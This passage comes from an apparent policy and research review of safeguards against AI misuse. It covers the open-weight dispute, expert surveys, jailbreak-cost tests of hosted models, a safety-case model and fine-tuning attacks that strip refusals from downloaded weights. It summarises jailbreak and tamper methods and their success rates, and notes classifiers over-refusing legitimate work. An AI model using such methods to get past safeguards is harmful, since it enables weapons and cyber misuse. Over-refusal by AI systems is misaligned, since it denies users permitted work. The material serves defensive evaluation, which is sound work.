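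Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, captured in May 2026.

| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs about two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Important components are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
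| Speculative | The idea exists, but nobody runs it in production | 1 |

The top rating means only that the parts are in use. Ansari assessed resistance to attackers separately, in a matrix that combines three levels of adversary capability with four roles: the developer of the model, the company or state that deploys it, the user, and the person who fine-tunes it. For each of the 12 combinations, Ansari judged a mechanism adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

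Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against users with little capability, six against users of medium capability, and three against the most capable users. None was adequate against a state-level deployer, though three gave partial protection: hardware that can prove which model is running, signed instructions, and usage limits. Output filtering was adequate in two of the 12 combinations, against the least capable users and the least capable deployers.

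The result for states follows almost directly from the question. A state that runs a model on its own computers doesn't send its requests through anyone else's filters or accounts, so those controls can't affect it. The decline among users is more informative for a developer choosing controls for a hosted model. It suggests that the available tools work much better against casual misuse than against a determined group, even when the provider controls access to the model.

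Ansari counted output filtering as inadequate against people with medium or high capability who fine-tune a model, while acknowledging that a separate classifier on the provider's servers can keep working after fine-tuning. The matrix rating, which doesn't account for that classifier, is appropriate for downloaded weights but probably too pessimistic for fine-tuning as a service, where the provider can keep the classifier running.

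To check the readiness ratings, Ansari gave descriptions of seven randomly chosen mechanisms to an engineer who had not seen the original ratings. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven items, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. The engineer did not rate the adversary matrix, which contains the study's most striking results, so those results are Ansari's judgement alone. Ansari ran no attacks and confirmed what the companies offered by searching their documentation for keywords. The study helps show which combinations of control and attacker deserve testing, but it doesn't replace the tests.

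### The dispute over withholding weights

Withholding a model's weights is the only decision that keeps all of the provider's other controls in force. It also has the widest side effects, because it stops everyone from downloading the model, including people who would have used it well.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such restrictions may move risk elsewhere without reducing it. The argument begins with the shortage of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Most countries therefore cannot train a leading model, but many can download a smaller one and adapt it.

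If governments restrict those downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services, or suppliers outside Western regulation. Activity that someone might have audited would then move to places where hardly anyone can audit it. In terms of the first calculation, a restriction meant to bring more attackers under control could reduce the share who face any control.

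Gomes supports this with evidence of people getting around other restrictions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Chip smuggling and office workers' use of forbidden tools show that people evade rules when they badly want something, but neither example measures how withholding a model affects misuse. People who switch to another model may also get a weaker one, in which case the restriction has still prevented some harm.

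The argument depends heavily on there being no governed alternative. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more activity where it can be audited, though people determined to escape oversight would still leave. Such services would help the Brazilian ministry that needs an affordable model more than they would help one that needs to keep its data in Brazil.

Gomes would prefer to allow wide distribution of weights and put the controls in the chips. Chips could keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and check in periodically with an authority. This would address the main weakness of controls on downloaded models, which is that they are hard to enforce. However, older chips without these functions would remain in use for years, and manufacturers would have to cooperate. Existing secure hardware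 also mostly relies on ordinary processors, which are too limited for large models. A model tied to approved installations would also not be open in the way supporters of openness usually want, because it would run only where an authority permits.

The same dispute became public in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as leading American models at much lower cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of improper distillation.

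On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fortune* counted 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. By 27 July there were 77, according to PPC Land, and by 3 August more than 270. Google and OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that both offer mostly closed models.

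The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition for three main reasons. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can fail or suffer breaches in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models also let many more people look for faults and develop controls. The signatories also make economic arguments about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data.

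The Hugging Face case gives some support to the argument about defenders, because an open-weight model was useful there since no one else's filter could block its use. But defenders and attackers benefit from openness at different speeds. A company can often repair software soon after finding a flaw, but protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer. The letter includes no figures for either side. Many of its signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from widely available models, which is a reason to examine their claims closely but not to dismiss them.

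Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments treat open ones.

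Amodei agreed with much of the letter's economic case but rejected its assumptions about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open weights make controls harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. He worried most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presented this as a concern to test before release, not as an established result.

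Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for less capable ones. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. Mandatory testing would weaken the excuse that a competitor will release a similar model anyway, but only if the competitor faces the same tests. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

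The *Economist* leader supports parts of both positions. It argues that a permanent block on powerful models would be unworkable, because Chinese developers have a large home market and would continue without American customers, and undesirable, because the few people with access would gain great power and society would have to absorb several advances at once when the models finally came out. But it favours a period of evaluation and a staggered release, starting with trusted institutions. That would give defenders a head start without keeping the model closed forever.

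The letter's signatories and Anthropic both oppose a general ban, and they disagree mainly about when evidence of danger should count. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Irreversibility favours Amodei, because by the time anyone has demonstrated a serious harm from an open-weight model, its developer can no longer withdraw it. That is a good reason to test capable models before release, but it does not settle how often the tests should lead a developer to withhold the weights.

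### What experts expect to work

Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers have asked specialists for their judgement. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. Risto Uuk and colleagues chose the measures from published literature and refined the list at a workshop. They then approached 303 people with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

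Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues identified eight priorities from the ratings and the combinations. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

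| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Safety incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| External assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Independent audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Company governance focused on risk | 59–79% |
| Risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% |
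| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |

Only filtering can directly stop a user from getting a harmful answer. Most of the other measures help someone discover a problem or press a company to deal with it. For example, an audit can reveal that a filter doesn't work, but the company still has to find one that does. The survey therefore gives more guidance on how to supervise a developer than on which controls the developer should choose.

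At least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible. The measures most often judged infeasible were identity checks on customers (9%) and unlearning, which removes a particular ability from a trained model (8%). Both also scored relatively low for effectiveness. In written comments, experts questioned whether an ability would stay removed after unlearning and whether unlearning would be much use for open models. Some also worried that filtering training data would take a lot of work and make models less capable.

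Rankings also changed with how Uuk and colleagues asked the question. A ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher as part of a combination than when rated alone, while access for vetted researchers ranked lower. This could mean some measures work better together, but Uuk and colleagues caution that it might just reflect inconsistent answers to a long and complicated survey.

The survey is weak evidence that a control works, mainly because respondents were told to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This made the answers easier to compare, but it meant they didn't reflect whether a measure could be enforced. Respondents did not fully weigh the downsides, so the results provide little evidence about side effects, and the survey did not ask how long a measure would last. The results are therefore opinions about effectiveness under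 favourable conditions, and they don't distinguish a filter on a provider's servers from the same filter in a downloaded system.

Agreement also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Even if 90% of experts think a control would help, they may all expect it to help only slightly. The sample is another reason for doubt, because only a quarter of those approached completed the survey, and another 29 people started without finishing. People from industry made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of respondents, so the people most likely to know how a control performs in practice were underrepresented. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for data on incidents, costs and safety outcomes.

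*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger expert study, drew on 272 experts and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. It covered how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable and who should be responsible, but not how well different measures would work, which the researchers recommend studying separately.

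A forecasting study comes closer to estimating effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

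These specialists thus expected the combined measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This estimate is more useful than the percentage of experts who agree, because it shows how much the specialists expected the measures to achieve. But it doesn't separate out the effect of withholding weights. Much of the reduction could come from screening DNA orders, which would work even if every model's weights were public.

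The specialists were less successful at predicting the pace of AI. Most thought that no model would match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. The underlying study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median estimate of epidemic risk rose to 1.5% in scenarios that included this ability. An error of five years or more matters for choosing controls, because experts who expect dangerous abilities to arrive slowly may also overestimate how long a control will remain strong enough.

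Experiments can at least narrow such disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a randomised trial by Active Site that tested whether language models helped novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. After they learned the results of the mid-2025 trial and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. The trial gave them better evidence, but people who see each other's answers can also converge on a shared mistake.

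## Tests of controls on models served through an API

Testers can replace some of this guesswork by attacking a control and recording how much time or money it takes to get past it. They have done this most thoroughly with hosted models. The results vary widely between companies and with the method of attack.

### From a request to an answer

If a user asks a hosted model for help with a biological weapon, an input classifier on a well-protected service checks the request first and may reject it before the model starts to answer. Anthropic's version is among the best documented. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company trains one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, and includes plenty of harmless material to limit false positives. It generates the training examples from written rules, which it calls a "constitution", so it can respond to a new threat by changing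 the rules and generating new examples.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, but models may not be getting much better at this on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when tested without the full set of controls. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that, without those outer controls, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information about viruses.

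An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic's earlier version checked the answer alone, which attackers could exploit. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Perez and Sharma (2026) describe a replacement that checks the answer together with the whole conversation. They combine it with linear probes, simple classifiers that measure the model's internal activity instead of checking its words. OpenAI uses similar classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they can stop an unsafe answer partway.

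Account monitoring and patching work over days instead of seconds. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider might act on such signals. In its example, the provider suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally closes the account. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities, and identity checks make it harder to open another account. The provider also adds each new jailbreak it discovers to its training data, and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

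### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group started with 67 jailbreak components, most adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

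The attacks had to get the model to answer harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. The first round used 8 requests per area. An attack that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 new ones and, if it passed again, to the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area. Three automated graders checked each answer, which counted only if it was helpful and relevant and contained enough of the harmful detail.

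| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attempts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

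Experience made the attacker much more successful. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attempts were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random attempts. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also found.

For the two weaker models, the cost is what the team spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for a thrifty attacker who tries each attack on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. Excluding biology, that attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Neither estimate includes the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would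 pay.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The providers' outer filters are a likely reason. When the team sent its harmful requests without a jailbreak, SpaceXAI's service blocked more than 80% of the biological ones before Grok 4.5 began to answer, and Google's blocked at least 97%. Neither service blocked any of the explosives or cyber requests at this stage, and both models had universal jailbreaks in those areas. But blocking requests before the model answers can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's service let nearly all the chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the chemical attacks still failed, presumably because the model refused or a classifier stopped its answer partway.

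FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), appears to overstate the result for Grok 4.5. It says a $58 attack extracted harmful information in every area. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts towards the $58 figure if it is universal in at least one area, and none was universal for biology.

The group also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date controls so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types tested lets users reliably get practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The defences it calls for are public, and other developers already use them. They include screening a model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. Timm and colleagues stress that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, but argue that when a model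 falls short, better engineering could have prevented the failure.

A common minimum makes sense because someone who can't get harmful help from Claude Fable 5 can switch to Grok 4.5. It seems possible to close the gap between them. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July, so both had more than a year to improve them. SpaceXAI also made progress in biology, where the expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, and sometimes did worse.

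### How much "none found" proves

The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound, which FAR.AI calculated using a statistical shortcut, the rule of three. If each attack has a chance p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that 1,000 attacks all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work, and that finding one would take at least 333 attempts on average. Multiplying the number of attempts by the cost of testing each one gives the bound in dollars.

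Timm and colleagues write that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but their calculation gives a lower bound only on the average cost. If 0.3% of attacks worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 attempts, at less than a third of the average cost. They also give the same bound for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figure can't show which of these controls is strongest.

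The bound applies only to attackers who search the same pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing an attack based on the model's behavior, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, so the omission matters most for the two models with the best results.

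The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology, among 600 answers that members of the team checked by hand. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, even an attack that worked every time would score only 67%.

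The graders can't have missed successes that evenly, because they recorded the ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks for biology is weaker evidence than it appears. The hand check also included 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, but none was a real jailbreak, so the check could not show how many successes the graders would miss on those companies' models.

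### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without controls. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get help with biological misuse. On the later one, the same task took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

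The UK government presented the difference as an improvement between model generations, but the Institute did not name the systems, so some of it may come from differences between companies. The Institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Controls were much weaker outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the Institute, gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much effort companies put into their controls.

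In spring 2026 the Institute tested GPT-5.5's controls against malicious cyber use. The Decoder reports that developing a universal jailbreak took six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. That is close to the seven hours for biology in the earlier report, which suggests that strong controls are no longer confined to biology. But the tests covered different models and areas, so they don't show a trend.

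A few months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 with its 1,500 attacks. OpenAI had updated its controls in between, which may explain part of the difference. The method probably also contributed, since an expert with six hours can learn from each failure, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. FAR.AI again found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Institute found some that allowed the model to develop software exploits on its own, according to Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*.

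To compare the two measures, suppose an expert charges a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour. Six hours would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. The best hosted controls are thus effective against cheap, ready-made attacks, and they increase the time experts need from minutes to hours, but they have not reliably stopped experts.

### Refusals and computing costs

The clearest published figures on side effects are for Anthropic's classifiers. In January 2026, Perez and Sharma reported that their newer system refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. Some of those refusals were presumably correct.

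The new system also uses a fortieth of the computation of the team's baseline, a single classifier that reads whole conversations. It does this by using linear probes and by screening all traffic with a small classifier, which passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more computation. The figure does not compare the new system with the one Anthropic described in 2025, and it does not mean that screening adds a fortieth to the computation needed to run the model.

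These savings would matter little if the controls had become much easier to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a demanding definition of a successful attack, because getting full answers to seven of the eight questions would not have counted, whereas six would have been enough for FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Two developers can therefore both truthfully report that testers found no universal jailbreak while defining the term differently.

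An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. If one request in a thousand concerned advanced biology, and the model refused only requests of that kind, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean it refused half of them. Most customers would never notice, but a virologist might find the model unusable.

OpenAI chose stricter cyber controls for GPT-5.6 Sol, which block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The company accepts that this can interfere with legitimate use, and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The increase could come from better detection, a lower threshold for blocking, or both. Without a false positive rate, customers can't tell how much of the extra blocking is useful.

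FAR.AI's comparison doesn't measure false positives, because it contained only harmful requests. Anthropic's service blocked every one of them before Claude Fable 5 could answer, even without a jailbreak. A filter that blocked every request would get the same score, and Fable 5's users ran into false positives in daily use.

### From attack times to a release decision

Whether a jailbreak time of seven hours is reassuring or alarming depends on who is attacking and how much harm they could do. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could use such results to make a decision, through an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk below a stated threshold. Their example covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

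The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that someone misusing the model would need to make. Testers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many they get over time. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open so that the search isn't interrupted, but it tells them when it would have closed an account and adds the time they would have needed to get a new one, as estimated in a separate test.

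The next step is to estimate the expected harm per year. This is the number of attempts, multiplied by the average chance of success and the harm from each success. In the model, controls reduce the chance of success by using up the attacker's time. Clymer and colleagues express this as

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker makes, Q is how many they could make per month if nothing stopped them, and E(r) is the extra time they take to get past the controls. p_post and p_pre are their chances of success with and without the controls. An attacker who needs two months of the model's help and takes another four months to get past the controls has the same chance of success after six months as they would have had after two months with an unprotected model.

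In an example with invented numbers, five people a year each spend six months trying to carry out a cyberattack that would cause $100 million of damage. Without the model, each has a 1% chance of success, so the expected damage is 5 × 0.01 × $100 million = $5 million a year. Each month of help from an unprotected model would give an attacker 2 percentage points, or 12% over the six months. With the controls on, each attacker gets only two months of help, so their chance is 4%. The developer allows the model to add at most $25 million of expected damage a year.

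| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | $5 million | – |
| Model without controls | 12% | $60 million | $55 million |
| Model with working controls | 4% | $20 million | $15 million |
| One month after the controls fail | 5.3% | $26.7 million | $21.7 million |
| Two months after the controls fail | 6.7% | $33.3 million | $28.3 million |

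The developer can release the model only with controls, and only if it repairs them quickly enough. In the last two rows, someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the controls stop working altogether. The risk rises gradually because people who are partway through an attempt need time to benefit. An attacker who finishes one month after the jailbreak is published has had five slow months and one fast one, or about 2.7 months of help in total. With these figures, the added damage passes the threshold after a month and a half, so the developer stays below it if repairing the controls or restricting access takes one month, but not if it takes two.

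The number of attempts matters just as much. If ten people a year made the attempt, the model would add $30 million in harm even with its controls working, and the developer should not release it on these terms. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, which used their own example figures, the risk passed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They allow the developer one month to respond, but describe this period as arbitrary.

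In the model, a universal jailbreak is so damaging because an attacker has to find it only once and can then reuse it. If novices could match the Institute's expert, controls of that strength would barely reduce the risk, because seven hours is a tiny fraction of a six-month project. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer. Patching also forces the attacker to keep searching, because each jailbreak stops working after a while. In the example, the four months spent getting past the controls would have to come mostly from repeated searches and from replacing closed accounts.

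The weakest part of the method is its inputs, because experts have to estimate how many people will make an attempt, how long they'll persist and how likely they are to succeed, all with little evidence. Clymer and colleagues call the method "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and suggest making cautious assumptions, though too much caution could burden companies with false alarms. The method suits slow routes to harm, but if a few answers could enable an attack within days, a month would be too long to respond. The example covers only novices, so a developer would need a separate argument for well-funded groups.

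### Keeping the controls working

Users can't remove a hosted model's controls, so enforceability depends on the provider, and outsiders have limited ways to check that it runs strong ones. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's controls, OpenAI made several changes, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that the two companies might not give the Institute new models to test.

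*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's tests of two newer OpenAI models with their cyber controls switched off. The results help show what the models can do, and therefore how strong the controls need to be, but they provide no evidence that the controls are strong enough.

A control's durability depends on how quickly the provider learns about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Companies can also look for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it continues to search while the model is in use. It also reproduces each jailbreak that people report,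 fixes it and tests again. However, fixing one jailbreak doesn't show how many others remain.

Slow misuse, in which an attacker spreads innocent-looking questions over several months and accounts, is harder to test. FAR.AI chose requests that were plainly harmful and hard to present as innocent, and sent each attack as one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. These choices made the answers easier to grade but left out slow misuse. OpenAI's monitoring across conversations is meant to address such misuse, though linking separate accounts is harder than linking conversations within one account.

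A realistic test of that monitoring would need to last for months and hide the testers among genuine users. Clymer and colleagues recommend part of this. Their testers would keep working for long periods after release and look for new jailbreaks online and on black markets, as attackers would. But the testers would still work from a list of harmful requests that experts wrote in advance. If the experts missed a route to harm, the controls could pass every test without blocking it.

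## Tests of controls built into downloadable weights

Anyone with the weights can run a model without the filters, so the only controls that stay with a downloaded model are the ones its developer trained into it. The three main ones are refusal training, training a finished model to resist tampering or lose dangerous knowledge (unlearning), and filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

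To test these controls, researchers tamper with the model as an attacker would, usually by fine-tuning it, and then measure what it will do. They also record how much work the tampering took, in training examples, dollars of computing time, or training steps (small updates to the weights).

### How easily refusals come off

Refusal training costs very little to remove. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list several early studies that removed it. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 examples. Refusal training can also be removed from newer models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI cut the refusal rate of its gpt-oss-120b to nearly 0% with an extra round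 of training, while largely preserving the model's abilities.

How much it matters that a model's refusals can be removed depends on what the model knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, multiplies a model's score on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complies with. It does this before and after stripping the model's refusals, and the "safety gap" is the difference between the two results.

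Suppose a small model answers 35% of questions correctly and a large one 75%, and both comply with 10% of harmful requests before tampering and 90% after. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, the small model's score rises from 0.035 to 0.315, an increase of 0.28, and the large model's rises from 0.075 to 0.675, an increase of 0.60. The refusals were equally weak in both models, but the large model's score rose more because it answers more questions correctly.

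FAR.AI found this pattern in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The gap widened as the models grew. The score is rough, because random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, and a model that complies with a request may give useless instructions. But a developer that tests only the smallest model in a family could badly underestimate the danger of the largest. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the gap before training begins, when the developer can still change the model's size.

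### Training a model to resist tampering

Some methods try to make controls harder to remove. Circuit breaking changes the internal activity that harmful text produces in a model, while leaving the processing of harmless text unchanged. Other methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to make each attack less effective.

The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. In some of the earliest work on this discrepancy, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two supposedly tamper-resistant methods, TAR and RepNoise, in 2024. The inventors had tested against too narrow a range of attacks. Small changes in an attack's settings could be enough to remove such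 a defence, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*'s description of the findings.

Unlearning has similar problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which ten examples unrelated to the unlearned knowledge were enough. A model can't learn a field of biology from ten unrelated examples, so the knowledge must still have been there.

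Tests in 2026 covered more models and more attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could look successful even if it had ruined the model. When the team tried only to maximise harmfulness, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

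The team rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it also cut the model's score on the general test from 45% to about 18%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

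Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning or other training. Success rates against defended models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Defences built to resist fine-tuning may therefore be little help against other kinds of attack.

### *Deep Ignorance*

If dangerous knowledge is so hard to remove from a finished model, it may be better to keep it out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design, but the team filtered their training data differently, so it could attribute differences in biological knowledge to the filtering.

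The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for key terms from a list that another language model drew up from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier, which judges from the content whether to remove them. Because the word search deals with most documents, the classifier used only about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

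O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a smaller set used in the final phase. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of the documents.

The team measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could bear on weapons. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

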